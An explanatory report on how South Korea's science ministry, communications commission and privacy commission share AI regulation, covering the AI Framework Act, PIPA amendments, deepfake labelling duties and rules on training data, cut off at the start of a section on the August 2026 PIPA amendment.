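# Who regulates AI in South Korea: the Ministry of Science and ICT, the communications commission and the privacy commission

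## The three regulators and their first claims on AI, to 2024

Three South Korean government bodies share most of the work of regulating artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) promotes the AI industry and administers the AI Framework Act, the general AI law that the National Assembly passed in December 2024. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) enforces the country's privacy law. The Korea Communications Commission (KCC) oversaw broadcasting, telecoms and online services and protected their users. The Korea Media Communications Commission (KMCC) replaced it in 2025, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* lists the new body as the former KCC.

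Each regulator began its work on AI with powers that lawmakers had written for other purposes, and those powers largely explain what each one asked for.

### Mandates and powers

MSIT is an ordinary ministry, headed by a minister who makes its decisions. Its main statute for online business is the Telecommunications Business Act (available in English from the Korea Legislation Research Institute as *Telecommunications Business Act*). The act requires companies that run phone or internet networks to register with the minister. The minister can attach conditions to protect users or competition, and can order shareholders to sell their stock in a carrier if a holding threatens the public interest. Little of this applies to chatbots. MSIT does fine online companies, but the best-documented recent fine was small. *South Korea Trends and Developments* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the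 ministry's first penalty under new disaster-management duties for large online services, a fine of 5 million won (about $3,400) imposed on Meta in November 2024 for failing to report an Instagram outage. The ministry mostly spends money on the industry rather than collecting it in fines. *Ministry of Science and ICT Announces 2024 Work Plan* (Asia Economy, 2024) reports that the plan included about 770 billion won of government investment in AI for people's daily lives.

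The KCC's standing commissioners decided its cases together. Article 3 of its founding act, in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation, placed it under the President and made it responsible for regulating broadcasting and communications and "protecting users". The President appointed the commissioners, and under the later version of the act in CYRILLA, a collection of digital-rights laws, the chairperson also needed a confirmation hearing in the Assembly.

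The KCC's main power over online companies came from the Telecommunications Business Act, which MSIT also uses. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's list of articles shows that the Act covers prohibited acts (Article 50), fact-finding investigations (51), measures against violators (52) and penalty surcharges (53). For app stores that force developers to use their payment systems, the surcharge could reach 3% of relevant revenue, and Ko and colleagues report that the KCC wanted to double that to 6%. In July 2020 the KCC fined the three mobile carriers 51.2 billion won in a case about "free" 5G phones. According to Asia Economy's *'5G Free Phone' Fine 51.2 Billion Won*, the commission applied rates of 2.0% to 2.2% and then took 45% off.

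MSIT and the KCC already shared a second statute, the Network Act, which covers illegal content online, before either proposed anything on AI. Article 4 of the Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Act on Promotion of Information and Communications Network Utilization and Information Protection* gives policy-making to the minister "or" the commission.

Under Article 7 of the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), the PIPC sits under the Prime Minister but works independently. It has nine commissioners, only two of them full-time, and the political parties in the Assembly recommend five of the nine. It can fine a company up to 3% of its total sales, though it excludes sales unrelated to the violation when it calculates the fine. Anyone who withholds documents from its investigators to hide a violation, or obstructs an inspection by concealing material, risks up to two years in prison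 or a fine of up to 20 million won. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Personal Information Protection Act* (2023) also contains a clause added that year, Article 6(2), which requires new statutes on the handling of personal information to fit PIPA's purpose and principles. The PIPC could therefore object to another body's AI bill on legal as well as political grounds. Chambers' *Trends and Developments* lists Meta, AliExpress and the Worldcoin Foundation among the foreign companies the PIPC fined in 2024.

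In the National Assembly, bills from MSIT and the KCC go to the Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee. The PIPC's bills go to the Political Affairs Committee, which also handles the Fair Trade Commission, the competition regulator. One committee can therefore settle a dispute between MSIT and the KCC, but both committees must agree when either agency is in dispute with the PIPC or the Fair Trade Commission.

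The bodies had fought over jurisdiction before AI came up. In January 2021 the Fair Trade Commission put forward a government bill on online platforms, with rules on their contracts with sellers and penalties for practices such as shifting losses onto them. The KCC objected that the bill duplicated the Telecommunications Business Act, and promoted a rival bill. Kang reported in *Controversy Over Duplicate Regulations 'Onpleob'* that the rival bill was broadly similar but covered large platforms and added protection for users. Leading members of the two Assembly committees had to negotiate over which bill would proceed. Neither had become law by mid-2023, when the dispute resumed with MSIT as a third party. The KCC had announced a new plan for a platform user protection act that May, Ko and colleagues write, while MSIT preferred to amend the Telecommunications Business Act. A Fair Trade Commission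 official said in Asia Economy's *Nakao Regulation is Our Authority* that ministries with no experience of competition law could not possibly do the job. A year later the KCC took much the same approach to AI, seeking a new statute on the grounds of "user protection".

### MSIT's bill

Before 2023 the government's work on AI was mostly guidance. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 관련 주요 법안 발의현황 및 정책 동향* (2023), a law firm's survey of AI bills and policy, lists MSIT's AI ethics standards of December 2020 and its follow-up self-checklist of February 2022. The KCC published principles in June 2021 for protecting users of media services that use AI to recommend content.

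Within a single week in February 2023, lawmakers had before them proposals to give each of the three bodies authority over some part of AI. On 14 February, a bill that MSIT supported cleared its first stage in the Assembly. On the same day, a member filed an amendment to the Network Act that would have required companies offering AI-based recommendations to report their services to the KCC. On 20 February, a member proposed an amendment to PIPA that would have let the PIPC demand a company's algorithm if the algorithm had leaked personal information. Shin & Kim list both amendments with their Assembly numbers. Because both were members' bills, they are weak evidence of what the commissions themselves wanted, but they show that the Assembly had not settled on one AI regulator.

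The MSIT-backed bill, which merged seven earlier ones, was the most advanced of the three. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Act Fostering the AI Industry* records the vote of 14 February as one by the full science and ICT committee. A 2024 Legal 500 guide places it in that committee's Legislative Review Subcommittee, which fits better with the bill's later stalling. As its full title suggests, the bill aimed to foster the industry and make AI trustworthy. It would have let companies develop AI without prior government approval, created a national "basic plan" and an AI committee to steer development, and set ethical principles and requirements for high-risk systems. A December 2022 bill with the same title, probably one of the seven, explicitly called for allowing AI services first and regulating only where problems appear.

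That is roughly what one would expect from a ministry that funds the industry, and it was also what critics attacked most. APC (2025) says the legislation was publicly controversial for several years before the Assembly passed a version of it. The 2023 text lapsed, along with other pending bills, when the Assembly's term ended on 29 May 2024.

### The PIPC's reading of existing law

The PIPC did not wait for an AI law. On 3 August 2023 it published a policy on the safe use of personal information in AI, and it explained its reasoning in the Personal Information Protection Commission's *신뢰 기반 인공지능 데이터 규범, 첫 발 떼다* (2023), a press release. Companies complained that they could not tell whether their use of data broke the law. The commission's answer was that PIPA already applied and that what companies lacked was a reading of it. So it drew on its own past interpretations and decisions, and on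 court rulings, to set out how the act works at each stage of an AI project:

- When planning a system, developers should build privacy protection into the design and work with the company's privacy staff on risks.
- When collecting data, they should follow separate principles for ordinary personal information, publicly available information, video and biometric data. The commission accepted that large language models may have to use public information at least in part.
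- When training a model, they may use pseudonymised data (data that cannot identify a person without additional information) for AI research and development without asking for consent, provided they guard against re-identification.
- When offering the service, they must be transparent and respect people's rights over their data. The commission left the details of this stage to later guidelines.

The timetable included new legislation only for biometric data. For the rest, the commission relied on guidelines, a new "AI privacy team" to answer companies' questions, and a procedure it called prior adequacy review, in which a company describes its planned service and the commission works out with it how to comply, normally within 60 days. If the company then does what they agreed and the commission judges the result adequate, the commission takes no administrative action against it. This was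 a clever offer in 2023 because it gave developers a reason to bring their projects to the PIPC first, when no other body could promise them anything similar under an AI statute. Ko Hak-soo, the commission's chairperson, said it would not pursue "zero risk" at any cost, which put the PIPC closer to MSIT on the burden for industry than its role as an enforcer might suggest.

The privacy commission promised six sets of guidelines by the end of 2024, according to Smart City Korea's *Personal Information Commission announces major policy implementation plan for 2024* (2024). It also surveyed AI providers and found that publicly available training data can contain bank account and credit card details. Legal 500 reports that it recommended that providers do more to remove such details and tell users when people review what they type. On 15 March 2024, an amendment to PIPA that applies directly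 to many AI systems took effect. It lets people ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision that affects their rights or duties, and refuse the decision if the effect is material.

The PIPC's claim is limited to personal information. A chatbot that gives someone dangerous advice may do serious harm without breaking any rule on data.

### The KCC's plan, and how it compared

On 21 March 2024, six days after the PIPA amendment took effect, the KCC made its own claim with a work plan that included an "Act on the Protection of Users of Artificial Intelligence Services" (a working title). The proposal was a small part of a programme that also covered a new media law, false information online and the news pages of web portals. Asia Economy's *KCC Announces "Comprehensive Measures to Eradicate Fake Information"* (2024) mentions two elements: a compulsory label on AI-generated content when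 someone posts it, and a dedicated window where people could report harm from AI and seek relief. Legal 500 instead mentions a reporting system for the government on user protection matters and a basic impact assessment when an AI service is released. The "window" and the "reporting system" may or may not be the same idea. The KCC had not published the details, so any comparison with the MSIT-backed bill is between a legislative text and a few sentences of intention.

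With that caution, and taking the duties that Legal 500 finds in most of the AI bills of the period as a guide to the MSIT-backed one, the two proposals looked like this:

| | MSIT-backed bill (February 2023) | KCC plan (March 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is regulated | Companies that develop, use or provide high-risk AI | Providers of AI services, apparently at any level of risk, and those who post AI-generated content |
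| Which harms count | Harm to life, safety or basic rights in listed fields: health, infrastructure such as energy and water, hiring and credit decisions, biometric identification | Harm to users of AI services, including from AI content they cannot recognise |
| Which duties apply | Tell users in advance; check whether the system is high-risk; manage risks, keep documents and explain the training data | Label AI content; assess impact at release; report on user protection |
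| Who enforces | MSIT, which would also confirm whether a system is high-risk | The KCC, presumably; it had not said |

The bill and the KCC's plan overlapped less than the quarrel might suggest. A bank that screens loan applications with AI is using high-risk AI under the first column, and the applicant also has the new PIPA right to an explanation. Whether the KCC's plan would have helped the applicant depends on how the commission would have defined "user", which it had not yet done. The Telecommunications Business Act defines a "user" as someone with a contract for a telecommunications service, and a loan applicant has no such contract with the maker of the screening software. The KCC's label is meant for people who might be deceived by a fabricated video on a social network, a case that none of the bill's listed high-risk fields obviously covers.

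The main conflict was over consumer services built on generative AI, which produces text, images or video. Legal 500 notes that lawmakers were discussing a duty for these providers to notify users, like the one for high-risk AI. If the MSIT-backed bill had included that duty, the same company would have had to provide a notice under one law and a label under another, and answer to a different regulator for each. A third proposal, an amendment to the content industry law filed in May 2023, would also have required a label. The bills also generally allowed the government to add to the list of high-risk fields through subordinate regulation, so MSIT's authority could have grown without another vote in the Assembly.

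There was also a conflict of principle about timing, because MSIT's side wanted companies to be free to launch without approval and the KCC wanted an assessment at launch. The KCC had also not said whether it could hold up a release over the assessment. The two positions were compatible only if it could not and companies merely had to file the document.

The KCC's proposal seems to have stayed a plan throughout 2024. Shin & Kim's list of AI bills, which runs to June 2023, contains no separate AI user protection bill. Ko and colleagues, in a 2025 guide, still describe the KCC as developing a law tentatively named the "AI User Protection Act", together with non-binding guidelines on harm from generative AI. MSIT, which had a bill, was therefore ahead of the KCC, but by less than it seemed, because the ministry's supporters had to refile the bill after a new Assembly took its seats on 30 May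 2024.

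## How the Framework Act chose a lead ministry, 2024 to January 2026

Members of the new Assembly refiled many AI bills. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) counts 19 that went into the final Act: five from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two with sponsors from both. Both sides wanted a law, so the open questions were how much it should regulate and who should enforce it.

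The Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee merged the 19 bills on 26 November 2024. The committee handles bills from both MSIT and the KCC and could have split enforcement between them, but it gave the job to MSIT. The ministry had started work on the law years earlier. Park (2026) recounts in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* that MSIT had one of its agencies draft the law and convened four expert task forces between 2020 and 2023. The committee's members had less expertise. Eleven of the twenty were former journalists and only three had a scientific or technical background, and disputes over broadcasting took up much of their attention.

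Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, also makes the sharper claim that MSIT chose a single law for all industries to extend its authority while other agencies were competing for the same powers. Park is not neutral, having advised the ministry in 2021 against copying the EU's AI Act and later worked in a division of the presidential AI committee. Still, the claim fits the ministry's record. The part of MSIT that took charge of AI came from the old Ministry of Information and Communication, which had already stretched telecoms law to cover internet services and then platforms.

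MSIT made concessions to get its law. Civic groups attacked its principle of allowing AI first and regulating later. The National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting that clause in 2023, and the new Assembly removed it. According to Park, ministry officials have said informally that they needed the regulatory duties to win over civic groups and progressive lawmakers. If so, MSIT gained the power to enforce duties it had not much wanted.

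### Objections at the Judiciary Committee

On 17 December 2024 the merged bill went to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, the last stage before the full Assembly. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports that Jeong Hyang-mi, head of the copyright bureau at the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism, wanted the transparency article to make developers of generative AI disclose a list of their training data. Kim Hyun, a Democratic Party lawmaker, replied that the addition was unnecessary because the bill already deferred to other laws with special provisions. Yoo Sang-im, the science minister, said that Prime Minister Han Duck-soo had settled the matter that morning and that Jeong seemed to have bypassed the proper hierarchy.

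The other objections came from lawmakers. Kim Yong-min, also of the Democratic Party, objected that the bill let a presidential decree define the exemption for defence and national security, so the exemption could cover almost anything. Kim asked whether it might cover tracking lawmakers' locations, which Kim said had happened during the martial-law crisis earlier that month. Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party objected that MSIT's power to investigate companies, the power that makes it a regulator, was added only in the merged text. Park's recorded objection was about procedure and did not address whether MSIT was the right body to hold that power.

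Asia Business Daily's account does not name the KCC or the PIPC among the objectors. The two commissions may have seen little reason to oppose a bill that left their own statutes in place.

Yoo answered the defence question by saying that this was a basic law and that lawmakers should deal with matters needing their own rules in later bills. The government's manual for drafting statutes likewise says that framework acts set out general principles, plans and responsibilities, while individual laws fill in the specifics, much as separate acts on schools and universities sit under the Framework Act on Education. Yoo was talking about defence, but the KCC could use the same answer to justify a separate law on the users of AI services. Park reports that the committee's chair similarly urged members to pass the bill first and fix unfinished parts by amendment. The full Assembly passed it on 26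 December 2024. The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

### What MSIT can do under the Act

The Korea Legislation Research Institute's edition of the Act names MSIT as the ministry in charge. That makes MSIT the lead regulator for the duties in this Act, a much narrower role than regulating AI as a whole.

Article 4 applies the Act to conduct in Korea or abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, but exempts AI that serves only defence or national security, as the Enforcement Decree defines them. Under the interpretation in the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, the Act may even cover companies that have never put an AI system on sale in Korea, if their activity affects the market indirectly.

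Article 6 requires the science minister to draw up a master plan every three years with the other ministries concerned. The plan's stated purpose is to promote AI technology and industry and to raise national competitiveness. Article 7 gives a legal basis to a presidential AI committee, which had started work in September 2024. The President chairs it, and private-sector members must form a majority. Its functions, listed in Article 8, mostly concern policy, investment and infrastructure. Its one direct power over companies comes from Article 34, which lets it add to the safety measures that providers of high-impact AI must take.

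MSIT's own powers begin before a product reaches the market. A company must check whether its AI is high-impact, meaning that it is used in a listed field such as health care, hiring or lending and could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. If the company is unsure, it can ask the minister. In its press release *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the ministry promised an answer within 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 more. Eichen notes in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that this answer does not bind the courts.

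Under Article 40, MSIT can investigate when it finds or suspects a breach, or when someone complains. It can demand documents, inspect premises and order a company to stop or correct what it is doing. Article 43 then sets fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but only for three failures:

- not telling users in advance that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI;
- not appointing a representative in Korea, for foreign companies above certain thresholds;
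- disobeying one of MSIT's orders.

A company that skips the risk management required for high-impact AI therefore risks a fine only after MSIT has investigated and issued an order, and the company has ignored that order. The same applies to a company that fails to label AI-generated content.

These penalties are weaker than those of the other two regulators. The PIPC can fine a company up to 3% of its sales, which exceeds MSIT's maximum once the sales used to calculate the fine pass 1 billion won, or roughly $680,000. A large AI company could therefore face much larger fines from the PIPC than from MSIT, even though MSIT enforces the AI law.

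MSIT has also put off using its powers. When the Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the ministry announced a grace period of at least one year. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reports that the ministry would investigate during that time only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation. Lawyers disagree about whether the grace period covers corrective orders. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) treats them as part of the pause, while Eichen warns companies that the ministry can still issue them. Both readings can be right if the grace period is a policy about when MSIT will act and doesn't change its legal powers.

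### When another law also covers the service

Article 5 governs how the Framework Act relates to other statutes. According to Kim Hyun's summary at the Judiciary Committee, the main rule is that if another law has a special provision on a matter, that provision takes precedence. The Framework Act applies where no such provision exists.

The rule settles only conflicts over the same matter. Two laws often regulate different aspects of one service, and the company then has to obey both. Shin & Kim give the example of a service that uses AI to transform content that people upload. The Framework Act requires a label on the result. If the upload contains personal information, the company also needs a legal basis under PIPA for processing it and has to show people the notices that PIPA requires at collection. Shin & Kim suggest planning how to fit the label and the notices on a single screen. Article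 5 does not release the company from either law, and MSIT enforces the Framework Act while the PIPC enforces PIPA. DLA Piper also says that privacy, copyright and telecoms rules still bind AI businesses.

Article 5 is harder to apply when two laws impose similar duties on the same matter, such as slightly different notices to users. Someone then has to decide whether the other law's version is "special" enough to override the Framework Act's. The rule gave the KCC an opportunity, because if the Assembly passed a special law on AI users, its provisions would take precedence over the Framework Act wherever the two overlapped.

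### The deemed-compliance rule

The Act has a more practical way of avoiding duplicate work for high-impact AI. Article 34(1) requires providers to have a risk management plan, a plan for explaining results, measures to protect users, human oversight and records of these measures. Under Article 34(3), a provider that has already taken equivalent measures, as defined in the Enforcement Decree, counts as having complied.

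Before settling the draft, the Ministry of Science and ICT heard from the food and drug safety ministry, the financial and nuclear safety regulators, the industry ministry and the PIPC, among others. The result, according to Park, is a schedule in the final Decree of January 2026 that covers digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships. Companies in these fields are exempt from all or part of the Article 34 duties if they comply with the relevant sector law.

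Suppose a company sells software that diagnoses a disease from hospital scans.

1. The software is a digital medical device, which is one of the Act's listed fields. MSIT's guidelines tie high-impact status to the risk classes in the Digital Medical Products Act, and Park reports that only the highest class counts. Assume that this software is in it.
2. The company now owes the five measures in Article 34(1).
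3. It has already met its obligations under the Digital Medical Products Act. To the extent that the schedule treats these as equivalent, the company has also met the Framework Act's, and it need not build a second risk management system for MSIT.
4. It must still tell users in advance that the product runs on AI, unless that is obvious. This duty comes from Article 31, and the deemed-compliance rule reaches only the measures in Article 34. PIPA also continues to govern the patients' data.

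Park's description of the schedule does not include PIPA, the Telecommunications Business Act or the Network Act. PIPA's absence is odd, since MSIT consulted the PIPC and the duties plainly overlap. In Eichen's summary of MSIT's guidelines, "user protection" for high-impact AI includes ensuring developers collect data lawfully and with consent, telling users what data the company processes, and letting them object to decisions or ask for explanations. The PIPC already polices much of that. A company with a hiring tool could meet all of the PIPC's requirements, but MSIT would not automatically count that toward its own.

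The Decree also lets a business that offers a service built on someone else's AI rely on the developer's risk management, explanations and user protection, provided the business has not materially changed the system. Eichen notes that the business must still arrange its own human oversight and keep its own records.

### The 2025 reorganisation

While MSIT was writing these rules, the new government of President Lee Jae-myung turned the existing AI committee into the National AI Strategy Committee through a presidential decree of 4 September 2025. Shin & Kim's *‘AI 컨트롤타워’ 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025) compares the two. The old committee had 45 members and one vice-chair, and the firm describes its work as mainly advisory. The new one has 50 members and three vice-chairs, including a full-time one from the private sector. It also gained authority to coordinate AI policies and projects between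 ministries and to check whether they are carried out. A new council includes vice-ministerial AI officers from the participating ministries and deputy mayors from local government. At the end of December, the Assembly wrote the committee's new name and a wider mandate into the Framework Act. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), that change took effect on 22 January 2026, the same day as the Act itself.

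MSIT gained rank in the same autumn. Shin & Kim's *과기정통부, 「AI 핵심 프로젝트 TF」 발대식 개최* (2025) describes it at the end of September as newly raised to deputy prime minister level. The higher rank presumably helps its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, in disputes with other ministries, but it adds no power over companies.

Also in 2025, the KMCC replaced the KCC. The enforcement powers in the Framework Act belong to the science minister, so neither commission had a share in them. The KMCC still had to rely on its own statutes or persuade the Assembly to pass a new one.

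The Strategy Committee can put pressure on MSIT, though it does not investigate or fine anyone. In February 2026 the two issued the AI Action Plan, which also serves as the master plan under Article 6. Park reports that under Item 34 of the plan, MSIT is to amend the Framework Act and revise its subordinate rules.

### Should the ministry that promotes AI also police it?

Companies benefit from a single lead ministry because they can take questions about the Act to one help desk, read one set of guidelines and get one official opinion on whether a system is high-impact. Shin & Kim expected the Act to remove regulatory uncertainty, and the deemed-compliance rule spares makers of medical software some duplicate paperwork. But the Act makes regulation only modestly more predictable as long as the ministry's opinions do not bind courts and PIPA is missing from the schedule.

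ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, argues in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) that the statute is ambitious in combining strategy, promotion and regulation, but that its regulatory mandates are blunt. ITIF would have the ministries that know each sector design and enforce the rules. That might produce better rules for hospitals or cars, but it would not remove the conflict of interest, since sector ministries often promote their industries too.

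The conflict is easy to see in MSIT's case. Yang Seung-yeop, writing in 2025 about the Act's limits in social security, finds that it mixes European and American approaches and emphasizes promoting industry. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* accuses MSIT of weakening the Act further by deferring fines that were already tiny and declining to use the Decree to add fields to the high-impact list. The Assembly set the ceiling on fines in the Act, so MSIT is not solely responsible for their size, but it chose to defer them and to keep the list short.

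Park's evidence from the guidelines is more damaging. When a company uses an AI hiring tool, MSIT counts the company as the "user", so the tool's developer and reseller owe their duties to the company. As a result, the job applicant gets almost nothing from the Act beyond a possible mention in a voluntary impact assessment. The guidelines also largely exclude systems in which a human makes the final decision. MSIT has said that few current uses besides highly automated self-driving cars qualify as high-impact.

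In April 2025 a lawmaker proposed a bill to delay enforcement of the Act by three years, and MSIT publicly denied reports that it had decided on such a delay. This is some evidence that the ministry does not care only about industry. Still, the grace period gave companies part of what the bill would have given them, and with so few investigations allowed, MSIT's rule-writing is the best available guide to how it will behave as a regulator.

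Park criticizes MSIT for taking on too much authority, while IAPP criticizes it for using too little. Both can be right, because a ministry can want jurisdiction over AI without wanting to enforce much. That gives the other regulators their best argument for keeping their own powers. The job applicant's clearest right to an explanation still comes from PIPA, which the PIPC enforces.

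## Deepfakes and personal data: how powers are divided, 2025 to 2026

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording of a real person made or altered with AI. No single Korean regulator is in charge of deepfakes. MSIT enforces the Framework Act's labelling duty, which applies when an AI tool generates the content. The KMCC oversees online distribution and removal under the Network Act. The PIPC can act under PIPA if a company has used someone's face or voice without a legal basis.

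### One video under three laws

Suppose a man has a grudge against a former colleague. He uploads her photos and a recording of her voice to a video app, which a Korean start-up has built on another company's AI model. The app produces a convincing clip in which she admits to taking bribes. He crops out the label in the corner and posts the clip on a social network.

The first duties fall on the start-up. The Framework Act requires a company that offers generative AI to mark the output as AI-generated, according to Park Soo-hyung's *생성형AI 표시 의무 일부 완화* (2026). If sound, images or video are hard to tell from reality, the notice or label must be clear enough for users to recognise. According to Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?*, MSIT's guidelines allow flexible labelling while content stays inside a service but require a clear mark on deepfakes and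 on anything that leaves the service. If the start-up had skipped the label, it would have faced little risk of action from MSIT during the grace period.

The man has no duties under the Framework Act. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) explains that the labelling duty applies to "AI businesses", meaning developers such as Naver and OpenAI and companies that build services on their models. Someone who only uses AI output in their own content counts as a user, so he can crop out the required label without breaching the Act.

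Once the clip is online, the colleague has to turn to the Network Act. The act has long let people ask a site to delete or temporarily block a post that defames them or invades their privacy. It also lets the communications commission order a site to take down certain illegal content after a separate body has reviewed it. A revision in force since July 2026 added damages of up to five times the loss for spreading false or manipulated information. Park Min-kyung (2026), in *[7·7법 점검] ③ 중복 규제에 후속 입법 필요*, reports that more than 100 days later there was still confusion about whom the higher damages apply to. They do not apply to the social network, since the KMCC told a Republican lawmaker in the United States who had complained about the revision that it excludes platform companies from damages, as Hong Ji-hoo reported in *방미통위, 개정 정보통신망법 관련 美공화의원 서한에 "국적 차별 없다" 회신문 송부* (2026).

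The network also has no clear duty to keep the label that the start-up must attach to the clip. Park Ji-yeon, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, raised this gap at a seminar on 16 November 2026, which Hong Ji-hoo covered in *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백* (2026). Park wanted a separate law on platforms rather than another amendment to the Framework Act. Jeong Ju-yeon's *AI기본법 '표시의무', 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가* (2026), a paper for the start-up group Startup Alliance, had already warned that labels might not survive distribution and that the labelling duty could end up as a formality.

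PIPA is relevant because the colleague's face and voice are personal information. It binds "personal information controllers", meaning people and organisations that handle personal information in files for their work. The start-up is a controller, but the man probably is not, because he was acting privately. The PIPC could ask the start-up what legal basis it had for processing images of the colleague without her consent, and what it did with them afterwards.

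In January 2026 the PIPC opened a preliminary review of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after reports that people had used it to make sexual deepfakes, including some that appeared to show minors (Lee, *Grok under South Korean scrutiny after reports of sexually exploitative AI images*, 2026). A month later the PIPC joined privacy authorities from other countries in a statement on AI-generated content (Asia Business Daily, *International Data Protection Authorities Join Forces on Grok-Driven Deepfake Concerns*, 2026). The review means the PIPC sees image generators as part of its job, but it is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

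So the start-up answers to MSIT for labelling the clip and to the PIPC for using the colleague's face. These duties are compatible, but the start-up's logs are harder to deal with. The lawyer Park Ji-yeon pointed out that companies need logs to establish who is responsible after an incident, but that logs can contain personal information about third parties whose consent is hard to get. Here, the log that could identify the man may also hold the colleague's photos and voice. Park wanted a clear legal basis for keeping such logs.

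If the clip had been sexual, making it would also have been a crime, and the police would have had a case against the man.

### Proposals to change the labelling duty

On 30 September 2026 the KMCC's chair, Kim Jong-cheol, presented the new commission's programme. *방미통위 1기 청사진 공개* (Park Soo-hyung, 2026) reports that it includes an amendment to the Network Act on AI labels. In March 2024 the KCC had already proposed a label at the point of posting, but the KMCC now planned to add it to the Network Act, which it already enforces.

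Lawmakers were meanwhile trying to change the Framework Act. Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, counts nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. Two of them concern labels. Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party filed one on 8 July, and Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party filed the other on 26 July. Together with the KMCC's plan, they would change the duties as follows:

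| | Labelling duty in late 2026 | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Label the output | Use a machine-readable label (Ahn Cheol-soo's bill) |
| Company offering a service built on the AI | Label the output | Use a label people can recognise (Ahn Cheol-soo's bill); no label for routine editing (Kim Woo-young's bill) |
| Person who posts the content | None | Label it, and do not damage or forge labels (KMCC plan) |
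| Portal or platform | No clear duty | Manage whether AI content carries a label (KMCC plan) |

Only the KMCC's plan would apply to the man and the social network. A person who fakes a confession is unlikely to label it as fake, so the labelling duty on people who post would mostly affect honest users. The ban on tampering with labels is more useful, because showing that he removed a label should be easier than showing that the clip is false and that the damages provision covers him.

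The platform's duty would depend on recognising AI content after someone has cropped it. Ahn Cheol-soo's bill could help, because a machine-readable mark need not sit in a corner of the picture. But the bill would amend MSIT's law, while the platform duty would be in the KMCC's. The two would work well together only if platforms can read the marks that developers use.

Kim Woo-young's bill mainly responds to complaints from the content industry that the duty could cover small edits such as background generation and colour correction. It would exempt AI that only assists with standard editing, and also AI that does not substantially change the user's data or its meaning. The fake confession would not be exempt, because it completely changes the meaning. Background generation is less clear. A new background can place someone at a crime scene, but because either exemption is enough on its own,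 a company could argue that adding it was standard editing even if it changed the meaning. The bill would also let cultural products carry the least intrusive label that works, to avoid spoiling a film or exhibition.

MSIT is working on its own revision of the Act. Hong Ji-hoo reports that a study group set up in March 2026 met 49 times and that the ministry planned a public hearing on the result in December. The main change would be to the categories of people and companies the Act binds. The gap in the bribery example starts with those categories, so the ministry could close some of it by changing them, though Park Ji-yeon advised leaving platforms to another law.

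The KMCC planned ethical principles for broadcasters, also due in December. A human would have to make the final check on AI material, and AI content would need an on-screen or audio label. News programmes would be told to avoid AI recreations of real people and AI "evidence" that viewers could mistake for real footage.

### The AI crime council

The KMCC now also brings the other agencies together. On 26 June 2026 it held the first full meeting of a ten-agency council on AI crime. The other members are MSIT, the PIPC, the police, the Fair Trade Commission, the Financial Services Commission, and the ministries for justice, foreign affairs, gender equality and family, and food and drug safety.

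Shin & Kim's *AI 범죄 대응 범부처 협의체 출범* (2026) lists the crimes that prompted the creation of the interagency council: sexual deepfakes, false advertising made with AI, and financial fraud. Officials had prepared a draft plan in three working meetings, covering prevention, detection and blocking, investigation, help for victims, and measures against repeat offences. The agencies agreed that they needed a permanent system for sharing information and analysing warning signs together. The KMCC was to announce the plan after consulting the National AI Strategy Committee.

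As described, the council has no powers of its own, and chairing its meetings does not let the KMCC give orders to MSIT or the PIPC. A victim who reports a deepfake to the police currently has to rely on someone else to tell the regulators responsible for the platform and the app. If the agencies build a shared system, it could notify both regulators.

### Why developers wanted unaltered personal data

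The PIPC's other main task in AI is deciding what personal data companies may train on. Here its powers grew substantially in 2026.

Developers complained that PIPA pushed them towards data too damaged to be useful. A system that detects scam calls has to learn how callers speak, and a delivery robot has to learn how pedestrians move. Jang Yu-mi (2026) explains in *AI 개인정보 특례 내년 3월 시행* that altering video, voice, images or text to hide people's identities can also destroy the behaviour, context or speech patterns the AI is supposed to learn.

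PIPA already allowed some training before the amendment. A company could ask people for new consent, find another legal basis for using their data for a new purpose, or use pseudonymised or anonymised data. For publicly available information, the PIPC's July 2024 guide accepted a company's "legitimate interests" as a legal basis if they clearly outweighed the rights of the people concerned. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing* (2025) describes the guide. These options were of little help to a company that already held thousands of hours of customers' calls and wanted to train on the original recordings.

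Such a company could apply to a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that suspends particular rules for a limited trial. According to the PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), approvals last two to four years. According to Kwon Eun-gu's *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* (2026), MSIT approved a sandbox trial on 6 May 2026 that collects video of trauma-room patients, many of them unconscious, without asking them first. The hospital must seek consent afterwards and remove identifying details. On the same day, delivery robots received permission to use original video. Kwon, a patent attorney, notes that the patients and pedestrians did not apply to take part in the trials.

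### The August 2026 amendment to PIPA

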